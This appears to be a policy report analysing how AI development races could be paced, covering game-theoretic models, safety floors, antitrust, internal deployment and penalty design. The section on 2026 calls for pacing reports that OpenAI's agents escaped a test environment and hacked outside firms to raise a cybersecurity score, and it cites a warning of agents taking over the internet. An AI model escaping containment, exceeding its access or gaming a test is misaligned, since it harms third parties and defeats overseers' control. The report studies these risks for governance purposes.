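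Hidden progress makes voluntary pacing harder. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead once the rival starts racing too. In the example with g = 0.8 and a 5% disaster rate, the firms can sustain pacing for lags of up to about 23 months. If the disaster rate is 4.2%, barely above the lower threshold, the longest workable lag is between four and five months. Above the upper threshold of 10%, pacing can survive any lag because the danger alone deters a firm from racing. Even so, openness doesn't guarantee pacing, because racing by both firms also remains an equilibrium at every lag.

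### Why faster safety progress can favour restraint

In this model, faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive, whereas in most models of risk compensation, developers take more risk when safety requires fewer resources. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the models represent safety improvements differently.

A higher g leaves the danger above the threshold unchanged, whereas safety work in Trammell's model makes every level of capability less dangerous. Less danger above the threshold leads to more risk-taking in Fudenberg and Koh's model too. If g stays at 0.8 but a new technique cuts the disaster rate from 5% to 3%, the firms can no longer sustain pacing. A technique could easily raise g and lower the disaster rate together. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 while the disaster rate fell from 5% to 3%, the firms would race both before and after the advance.

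The riskless region below the threshold also matters. When g rises, firms that pace themselves speed up capability development by exactly as much as the threshold allows. They fully compensate for the safety advance, but this does no harm because they keep the risk at zero. Trammell's developer has no such region, since any capability above zero carries some risk. If systems at Fudenberg and Koh's threshold also carried a small risk, firms that followed the threshold would hold risk steady at that level.

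The models also reward developers differently. Gan's labs compete for a prize that only one can win, so any lab's gain from speed is a loss to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the competition has no end point, and both firms profit from growing together for as long as they survive. The real industry has elements of both. Several companies sell AI at the same time, but if the first to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead, the competition would look more like Gan's contest and voluntary pacing would be less likely to last.

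### Raising the price of compute

A government might find it easier to make chips expensive than to supervise research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when a higher price for compute would make a race safer. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. In their notation, α and β have new meanings:

performance = B · (compute for performance)^β

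safety = A · (compute for safety)^α · performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of avoiding it. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and A and B are constants. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises.

Putting the first equation into the second shows that safety is proportional to

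(compute for safety)^α · (compute for performance)^(−θβ).

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), so it falls when θ > α/β. In that case, a higher price for compute makes the race safer because developers buy less of it. When θ < α/β, a higher price makes the race more dangerous.

When α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. If the chance of avoiding disaster starts at 80%, doubling all compute lowers it to 77% when θ = 1.5 but raises it to 83% when θ = 0.5. In the second case, a tax on compute would reduce safety.

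The tax falls on safety research as well as capability research. A limit on compute for capability research alone would avoid this problem, but inspectors would have to tell the two kinds of research apart. The effect of a tax could also change over time, since a safety advance that brought θ below α/β would make a helpful tax harmful.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and found that the condition held for identical developers, though they did not prove it. They also found that a modest subsidy to one developer often makes the race more dangerous, while a very large one can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because rivals cannot compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. This result depends on developers wanting performance only in order to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race.

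### The calls for pacing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the AI industry's own staff began publicly demanding pace limits. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

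On July 28, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, all from employees of frontier AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

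In their open letter, frontier lab employees asked for the ability to slow down AI development, but not for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter and said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the OpenAI incident showed how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce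 the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar arrangement with authoritarian ones.

Only the limits in the second and third steps would restrict pace. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which leaves its speed unchanged. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone would have achieved little anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators could make it easier for rivals to trust one another by shortening the time a company can hide its progress. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to the plan.

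### Profits and antitrust

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the warning about a race to the bottom but objected that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors have influence only when the government can impose serious penalties. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also saw a commercial motive in the proposal.

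The formal models partly support this suspicion. Gan's common rule is the pace that maximises the labs' combined profit, which is what a cartel would choose. By his payoff formula, it more than triples the labs' expected gain. But the whole increase comes from a better chance of surviving to collect the reward, and the model contains no prices for the labs to raise. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to support a limit that also protects the public. But it might choose the wrong limit, since it would not count customers' losses from delay or everyone else's losses in a disaster.

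Whether a limit protects the leading companies also depends on what it restricts. If every company must slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, but a ceiling on capability lets companies below it advance until they catch up, as the weaker firm does when the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves. A ceiling that rises as safety improves is therefore less open to the complaint that it protects incumbents than an equal speed limit is.

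Antitrust law is also an obstacle to an agreement among the companies, because it exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within days of his essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

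AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

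Felstead (2025) argues in the Lawfare article *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action can deter cooperation that would clearly benefit the public, such as joint safety testing. He suggests that Congress could pass a law protecting such work, perhaps modeled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Regulators could also announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of treating the agreement as automatically illegal.

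These answers work better for shared safety tests than for a shared slowdown. Felstead himself says in a later Lawfare article that a coordinated pause raises the antitrust problem most sharply. Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and an agreement on those terms would directly limit what customers could buy. Gan thinks the law could separate limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but that line would be hard to draw when better models are the main thing the companies sell. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether existing principles were enough.

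A pace limit written into law by Congress would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than making a deal with their rivals. It would also address Karpf's complaint about penalties. Companies would no doubt lobby over the limit, but Congress would set it.

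## How strict the rule must be and whom it must bind

A law that limits AI development must specify how strict the limit is and which companies it binds. A mistake in either can defeat the rule's purpose. Even a minimum safety standard that products already exceed can make them less safe. A strict cap can leave much of the risk in place if it doesn't cover one serious competitor or one kind of use.

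### A floor that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies products that two companies build in turn. A general-purpose developer, the generalist, trains a model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist, such as a company that sells tools to hospitals or law firms, adapts the model, can make it safer, and brings it to market. The two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a safety minimum for the generalist's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.

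In the simplest version, the companies choose only safety. Let β₀ be the safety of the generalist's model and β₁ the safety of the finished product. Suppose that revenue equals β₁, that the companies split it equally, and that each pays the square of the safety it adds. Their profits are

generalist: β₁/2 − β₀²

specialist: β₁/2 − (β₁ − β₀)²

Safety here is a quality that customers pay for, so it has no upper limit of 1 as a probability would.

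With no rule, each company adds safety until another unit would cost more than the half unit of revenue it brings in. Each stops at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety of 0.49 from the specialist only. The product already exceeds this, yet the rule causes its safety to fall to 0.49. The generalist can now leave all the safety work to the specialist, which must reach 0.49 before it can sell and still makes a tiny profit. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245. Without the floor, adding no safety would not have been worthwhile for the generalist, because a specialist starting from zero would have stopped at 0.25.

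A generalist that adds nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375. Floors below 0.375 therefore have no effect, while floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety. Within that range, lower floors reduce safety more, by as much as a quarter. The table comes from solving the game at these values.

| Floor | Safety added by generalist | Safety of product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
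|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 on specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 on specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 on generalist | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 on generalist, 1.00 on specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Trammell would call this crowding out, since the generalist does less safety work because the law makes another company do more.

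Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs like these, there is always some weak floor on the specialist that backfires if both companies receive part of the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because the product has to reach it. The range of harmful floors widens as the generalist's share of revenue grows. In the example, it runs from about 0.30 to 0.50 if the generalist takes 80% of the revenue, and from 0.45 to 0.50 if it takes 20%.

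In the full model, the companies choose performance as well as safety. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety in this model too, whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. If customers would not have paid for any safety, there would be none for the floor to reduce. Regulating the generalist alone does not backfire, because the specialist builds on whatever safety it receives. Some floors still lowered safety in simulations where the companies could negotiate their shares after learning the rule.

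### Why two floors can help both companies

Floors of 0.50 on the generalist and 1.00 on the specialist double the product's safety and raise both profits by a third. Without the floors, each company would add too little safety, because it pays the whole cost of what it adds but receives only half the revenue. If they promised to add 0.50 each and the generalist did so, the specialist would earn 0.31 by adding 0.25 but only 0.25 by adding the promised 0.50. The generalist can foresee this, so it would not keep its promise either. With both floors in place, each company can invest knowing that the other must do the same.

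A floor of 1.00 on the specialist alone would make the product just as safe, but the generalist would do only enough to keep the specialist in business and would take all the profit. Any extra cost would then drive the specialist out. A token floor on the generalist isn't enough either. With a floor of 0.10 on the generalist and 0.45 on the specialist, safety still falls to 0.45. In this example, a generalist floor of at least 0.25 prevents the floors from backfiring, because the specialist always adds at least 0.25.

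A strict floor can become a weak one when safety gets cheaper. Suppose only the specialist must meet a floor, set at 0.80, well above the product's unregulated safety of 0.50. If a new technique then halves both companies' safety costs, the product's safety would rise to 1.00 without the rule. With the floor, the generalist stops adding safety and the product stays at 0.80, so it gains nothing from the advance and is less safe than it would be with no rule. Adding a floor of 0.30 for the generalist or raising the specialist's floor to 1.00 would prevent this.

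The result is a warning about laws that regulate AI in medicine or hiring but not the underlying models. It is less informative about disasters, because it depends on the assumption that a specialist can pay to make up for whatever safety the generalist leaves out. A hospital supplier could probably stop a model from giving bad dosage advice, but it has little chance of correcting a model that is trying to escape human control. For that kind of danger, a safety floor has to bind the developer of the underlying model.

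### When a rule forbids risks worth taking

Strict rules can also do harm. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two developers for a large prize. Safe development moves at speed 1 and unsafe development at a higher speed, s. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability p. Over many races, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

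If everyone develops safely, the developers collect prizes at a rate of 1. If everyone develops unsafely, they finish s times as fast but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. Unsafe development is therefore better for developers as a group when

s(1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/s.

With s = 1.5, the dividing line is a risk of 33%. Under competition, developers still choose unsafe development up to a risk of 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if something made them develop safely. Above 78%, they develop safely without any rule. Below 33%, a sanction that stops unsafe development makes them worse off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

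In the simulations, safe developers can punish unsafe rivals by giving up some of their own speed to slow them down. Over-regulation appears when the risk is low and punishment is very efficient, slowing the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. Rewards that speed up safe developers do not cause over-regulation, but they usually reduce unsafe development less than punishment does in the middle range of risk, where a reduction is needed.

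A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing unsafe development only when the risk is above 33%, but it may not know the risk of a new technology until people are using it widely. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, suggest instead letting developers choose whether to sign a binding promise to develop safely, and punishing only those who sign and then break it. In the simulations, developers refuse to sign when the risk is low and take the risks that benefit the group. At intermediate risk, many sign and comply, partly because safe developers protect themselves by developing unsafely when a rival refuses to sign.

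Both papers count only what the developers gain and lose, and a failure costs nobody else anything. Suppose each failure also costs outsiders h times what the developer loses. Unsafe development is then worthwhile for everyone taken together only if

s(1 − p − hp) > 1, or p < (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

If outsiders lose nine times as much as the developer, the dividing line falls from 33% to 3.3%. Over-regulation is a reasonable worry when the likely failure is a bad product launch, but much less so when the failure is a disaster that kills people who had no part in the race. Voluntary promises are also poorly suited to preventing disasters, because a developer that refuses to sign may go on endangering everyone else.

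### The lowest risk and the greatest benefit

Even a planner who counted everyone's losses would not always want the lowest possible risk. In the one-developer model from Trammell's *notes on risk compensation*, building nothing minimises risk, however much safety work (S) anyone has done. A planner maximising expected utility uses the same formula as the developer, C = S − k, but with its own value of k, which measures how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe.

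At S = 2, a planner with k = 3 allows no capability, because no amount is worth its risk, so the risk is zero. At S = 4, capability is safe enough to be worth having, so the planner chooses a capability of 1 and accepts a 22% risk. Since even a planner with full control and no rivals can take more risk after a safety advance, a rise in risk does not by itself prove that a rule has failed.

But taking that risk raises the planner's expected utility by only about 4%, from 3 to about 3.12. A 10% cap would keep about 70% of the gain with less than half the risk, so a planner that doubted its estimates could choose a stricter cap and give up little expected utility.

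The best cap depends heavily on k:

| Value of k | Risk chosen at S = 2 | Risk chosen at S = 4 | Risk chosen at S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 53% | 59% |
| 3 | 0% | 22% | 50% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

These risks keep growing only because the model has no ceiling on useful capability. With a ceiling, they would eventually fall, as they do for the developer.

### Whose valuation should set the cap

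The model measures k in units of capability, so k depends on how much a person expects to gain from AI. Someone who values survival as much as the developer does but gains a third as much from each unit of capability has a k three times as high. Most people own no shares in an AI company, so their k is probably higher than a developer's.

At S = 4, a developer with k = 1 chooses a capability of 3 and a 53% risk. That choice gives someone with k = 3 an expected utility of 2.83, less than the 3 they would have with no AI. People with k = 3 would therefore prefer a ban to a cap based on the developer's values.

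A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that AI companies and safety researchers want such different things, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell replied that their values probably differ too, since a person who mainly wants great benefits for people alive today has more reason to hurry than one who cares about the distant future. The distinction affects what a regulator can do, because better evidence could settle a disagreement about the size of the risk but not one about how much risk a society should accept.

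Counting everyone's values does not produce a single answer either, because the result depends on how those values are compared between people, even when the facts about AI stay the same. In a society of three people with k = 1, 3 and 9, at S = 4, if a unit of capability counts as equally valuable to all three, the average k is 4.3 and the best policy is a ban. If life without AI counts as equally valuable to all three instead, a unit of capability is worth 1, 1/3 and 1/9 to them. The average is then 0.48, which corresponds to a k of 2.1 and a risk of 38%.

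Technical assessors can estimate a system's risk, but they have no special authority to decide how strict the rule should be. A legislature has a better claim to decide, because it answers to some of the people who would bear the risk. However, it does not represent people in other countries or future generations, whom a disaster could also harm.

### Developers outside the rule

A well-chosen level does less good if an important competitor is exempt. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues, five teams race without knowing anyone's capability, and the risk is 80% with no floor. The table shows the risk if every team must meet a floor and if one team is free to choose its own safety level.

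| Safety floor | Risk if all five must meet it | Risk if one is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 29% |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |

The exempt team already wins more than half the time under the 90% floor. Raising the floor to 100% removes all the danger from the other four teams but makes the exempt team even more likely to win. A stricter floor lowers the risk in every row, so partial coverage doesn't justify a weak rule. But once the floor is high, covering the last team reduces risk far more than tightening the rule on the others.

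The calculation assumes that the exempt team is as likely as any other to be highly capable. Small developers are often less likely to be, and lawmakers have a reason to exempt them. Han and colleagues point out that heavy regulation is harder on start-ups and can leave a few large companies in control of the market. Exempting a company that could not build a dangerous system reduces safety very little, but such companies are hard to identify. New York's revenue threshold, for example, would miss a new company that used investors' money to train a powerful system before it earned anything. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would catch that company but miss dangerous systems that needed less computing power.

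Countries that set their own floors can repeat the companies' race at a higher level. Suppose two countries have two teams each, with the same assumptions as before. With no floors, each team chooses a safety level of 25%. Now each government sets a floor for its own teams and wants one of them to win. If both floors are at s and one government lowers its floor by a small amount ε, its country's chance of winning rises by 4ε/3, which is worth 4εs/3. But its teams would have won half the time anyway, and their AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/2. The governments stop cutting when

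4s/3 = 1/2, so s = 37.5%.

National floors lower the risk from 75% to 62.5%, because they stop each country's companies from undercutting one another. A shared floor of 90% would lower it to 10%, but either government could then gain by relaxing its own floor.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines a leading country that restrains its companies while a rival country races. The rival starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader therefore has more room to slow down than its six-month lead suggests. That room shrinks quickly if the rival can do more of its own research. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

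In Gan's scenario, a domestic monthly risk cap raises the world's risk, and so does a domestic delay before companies may use new models for AI research. Both rules lower the risk from the leader's own systems. But they slow the leader mostly near the end of the period, when systems are most dangerous, and this gives the rival time to catch up at a high level of capability. Gan also assumes that the rival learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Rules that reserve a share of computing power for other uses spread the delay more evenly over the period.

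These results show that a government should judge a domestic rule by total risk, including the risk from countries that the rule doesn't reach. The results rest on assumed numbers, so they don't establish that an American risk cap would make the world less safe. Slowing the spread of ideas or the rival's own research would give the leader more time.

Open-weight models make both tasks harder. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. If a domestic law exempted open-weight models, foreign rivals could copy more and catch up sooner. Modification is also a problem for rules that rely on specialists. Laufer and colleagues assume that a specialist can only add to a model's safety, but acknowledge that later training can remove it, especially when the weights are open. A safety floor for the original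 developer would then have to cover what others could turn the model into, because a regulator could not find every user or recall every copy.

### Systems that a company never releases

A rule that applies only to released models can miss the most dangerous systems, even if it binds every developer. According to Mills, by November 2026 many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal would not make it safe.

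A company can benefit greatly from a model it never sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes systems that write code, run experiments and help design their own successors. Inside a company, such a system may have fewer safeguards than a public chatbot and more freedom to act, including permission to start training runs. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will always be used inside companies first, and that competition may lead companies to release less.

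Trammell's model can show what happens when a risk cap covers only released systems. Suppose the developer has k = 1 and each unit of capability is worth half as much inside the company as on the market. The developer can release a system that meets the cap while using a more capable one internally, and the risk depends on the most capable system in use anywhere.

| Rule | Risk at S = 2 | Risk at S = 4 |
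|---|---|---|
| No cap | 39% | 53% |
| 20% cap on released systems | 20% | 24% |
| 5% cap on released systems | 5% | 36% |
| 5% cap on all systems | 5% | 5% |

At S = 2, powerful systems are too dangerous to be worth using internally, so the release caps work. When safety work doubles, internal use becomes worthwhile, and the developer exceeds the cap internally, where the rule doesn't apply. Under the 5% release cap, this doubling raises the risk sevenfold. The stricter release cap then leads to more risk than the looser one, because a developer that earns less from its public product has less to lose.

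The size of this effect depends on the value of internal use. If a unit of capability were worth only a quarter as much inside the company, the developer would have no reason to exceed either cap. The value of internal use is likely to grow as AI does more of the building of AI.

Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. Kwon and Casper explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a report on a new model begins only at release. Both laws do require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. They also require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the term.

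The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, has a wider gap. It would forbid companies to deploy systems that break its rules, but it counts a system as deployed only when it can be used outside the developer's custody. The EU's AI Act probably reaches further, because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". But under the Code of Practice, a company is expected to provide a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market.

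Replacing "release" with "first use" in a risk cap would help, but it would still be unclear when use begins. A public product has a launch date, but researchers inside a company may try out a model, connect it to more tools and gradually come to depend on it, with no obvious moment for a safety decision. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change seemed large enough to report. A cap on internal systems would therefore need to apply throughout their use and require a new assessment whenever added training, tools or permissions exceed set limits.

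## Enforcement: making compliance pay

In the models so far, developers always obey a mandated limit. When five teams race under a 90% safety floor, no team chooses 89%, and a developer under a 20% risk cap builds exactly what the cap allows. A real developer can break a rule and hope to get away with it, so a limit holds only if obeying it is the better choice for the developer.

### How large a penalty must be

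Suppose a developer gains G by breaking a rule. The regulator catches violations with probability q, and a developer that it catches pays a penalty F. Compliance pays when

q × F ≥ G.

To deter a violation, the penalty must be at least twice the gain from it if the chance of detection is 50%, and at least ten times the gain if the chance is 10%.

Cheaper safety can raise G. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the one-developer model in *notes on risk compensation*, with k = 1. At S = 2, the developer's expected utility is 1.157 if it obeys a 20% cap and 1.213 if it ignores the cap, a gain of 0.056. At S = 4, the utilities are 1.514 and 1.889, a gain of 0.375. The gain grows because the cap restricts capability more at the higher S, lowering it from 3 to 0.89 at S = 4, compared with from 1 to 0.45 at S = 2.

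| | S = 2 | S = 4 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from ignoring a 20% cap | 0.06 | 0.38 | 1.48 |
| Penalty needed at 50% detection | 0.11 | 0.75 | 2.96 |
| Penalty needed at 10% detection | 0.56 | 3.75 | 14.8 |

A fine that easily deterred violations at S = 2 may therefore be far too small after the next safety advance. If the regulator also tightens the cap to 10% at S = 4, so that the advance lowers risk, the gain from ignoring the cap rises to 0.61, and the penalty needed at 50% detection rises to 1.22. Pace limits have the same problem. At S = 2, a limit of C ≤ 1 needs no enforcement because the developer would choose 1 anyway. At S = 4, the same limit needs a penalty of 0.66.

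These penalties are large. At S = 4, a developer that obeys the 20% cap is only 0.51 better off than if it built nothing, so the 0.75 penalty exceeds its entire gain from operating lawfully.

In a race, a lab can also cheat to take the market from competitors who obey. In Gan's three-lab race, a lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the commercial prize 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. If it got that lead by secretly breaking a pace limit, its expected winnings would rise by about 65%, before counting the extra danger. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about 1.3 times an honest lab's expected winnings to cancel that gain.

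Making safety easier to achieve doesn't always make cheating more attractive, though. In Armstrong and colleagues' five-team race with a 90% safety floor, a team that secretly ignores the floor raises its expected payoff from 0.18 to 0.30. If a new technique halves the speed lost to safety, the gain from cheating shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03, because cutting safety now adds less speed. These teams, unlike Trammell's developer, want capability only in order to win, so the direction of the effect is uncertain for real companies.

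Rivalry also makes each team's compliance depend on whether it trusts the others to comply. If the other four teams in the original race all cut their safety to 55%, a team that kept to the 90% floor would win only about 2% of the time. A regulator therefore has to convince each developer that it will catch rivals who go below the floor.

### Penalties after a disaster

Making developers pay for the harm they cause seems to solve the problem of outdated fines, because a regulator wouldn't have to recalculate the penalty after every safety advance. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that liability "scales automatically with the risk" and leaves the choice of precautions to AI companies, which often know the cheapest ones.

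The scaling stops, however, when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might have to pay $100,000. That person will treat the liability as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and may spend too little on making it safe.

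In Shavell's model, a party with assets y that could cause harm h chooses the level of care x that minimises

x + p(x) × (the smaller of y and h),

where p(x) is the probability of an accident. Suppose that care costing x million dollars lowers this probability to 1/(1 + x), and that an accident would do $10 billion of harm. A company that could pay for all of it would spend $99 million on care and accept a 1% risk. A company with $100 million would spend $9 million and accept a 10% risk. (The example assumes, as Shavell does, that care doesn't use up the assets.)

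The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. However, the rule does not limit how much of the activity the company carries out.

A disaster that destroys the developer removes the threat of liability entirely. Trammell's developer already has a utility of zero after a catastrophe, and a fine cannot make that worse. Fines that arrive only if there is no catastrophe can even increase the danger. They change the developer's expected utility from breaking the cap to

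exp(−C/S) × (C + k − qF).

The expected fine makes survival less valuable to the developer, as a lower k would, so the developer's best choice of capability rises from S − k to S − k + qF. With S = 4, a fine of 1 and a 50% chance of detection, the developer still breaks the 20% cap and raises its capability from 3 to 3.5, which increases the risk from 53% to 58%. This kind of fine would have to reach 1.77 to deter the violation, compared with 0.75 for a fine that the developer pays whatever happens.

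Current fines are small compared with developers' revenues. New York's RAISE Act allows at most $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the law's $500 million threshold. OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion in late 2026 according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune, takes in $1 million in under eleven minutes. Fines under the EU's AI Act scale better with revenue. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. At a 50% chance of detection, a 3% fine would deter violations that gain a company up to 1.5% of a year's turnover. That may be enough to stop a company from failing to file a report, but it could gain far more by winning a race.

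### Stopping a violation before it pays

A regulator with the power to approve systems in advance can take away the profit from a violation as well as impose a penalty. Suppose it inspects each system before deployment and revokes the licence of any developer it catches above the cap. That developer can then deploy nothing, which leaves it with a utility of 1 in Trammell's model. By this report's calculation, a developer will obey a 20% cap if the chance of detection is at least 26% at S = 2, 42% at S = 4 and 48% at S = 10. The required chance never rises above 52%, however much safety technology improves, because losing a licence, unlike paying a fixed fine, takes more from a developer with better technology.

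This result depends on the loss of the licence. If the regulator only told the developer to reduce its system to the legal level, the developer would lose nothing by trying to break the cap and would sometimes succeed.

Han and colleagues' race model also supports controlling speed directly. In one variation, unsafe developers lost all their earnings from any round in which they were caught. This did not change the results, because the prize for finishing first was much larger than the earnings during the race. Sanctions that slowed unsafe developers did change their behaviour. The power to halt a training run is one such sanction. It also works before a company has a dangerous system to use internally, when a rule on public release would not yet apply.

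These powers are useful only if officials will use them. A government may hesitate to stop its leading company during a race with a foreign rival, and a company that expects this will take the threat of enforcement less seriously.

Bonds are another way to ensure that a violator can pay. A developer would deposit money with the government and get it back if it complied. The bond could be larger than the value of the lawful business, since a company that planned to comply would expect to lose only the use of the money. The government would have to confiscate the bond if the developer broke the cap, without waiting for a disaster.

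*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) studies a related rule that lets only parties with enough assets take part. The rule keeps out those with the weakest reasons to be careful, but it also excludes some whose work would be worth its risks, so the best requirement in Shavell's model is always lower than the full harm. A large bond for AI developers would likewise favour rich companies over new ones. That drawback seems easier to accept when the harm is a disaster than when it is a road accident or a chemical spill.

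### Developers who are behind

A fine can take only what a violator has or expects to have, so a developer losing the race may be the hardest to deter. The experiment Fernández Domingos and Han published in July 2026 gives some evidence of how people behave in that position.

Participants recruited online played companies in a race of at least five rounds. After the fifth, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Choosing Unsafe earned more in the round than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. The player who advanced furthest won a prize worth £2 and then faced a possible setback that would wipe out all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe.

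The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. This gap is uncertain because the researchers added the 10% group later and it contained a much higher proportion of South Africans. The gap was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

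The setback worked much like a penalty because it took everything and became more likely with each Unsafe choice. The 60% and 90% groups did not differ, which is a reason to doubt that harsher penalties alone would secure compliance. However, people playing for a few pounds may respond differently from companies that could lose billions.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice in the main analysis. Participants had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just done so, or about 1.8 times if their own last choice had been Safe. In the model the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the ratio fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore reflect pairs that were more aggressive throughout.

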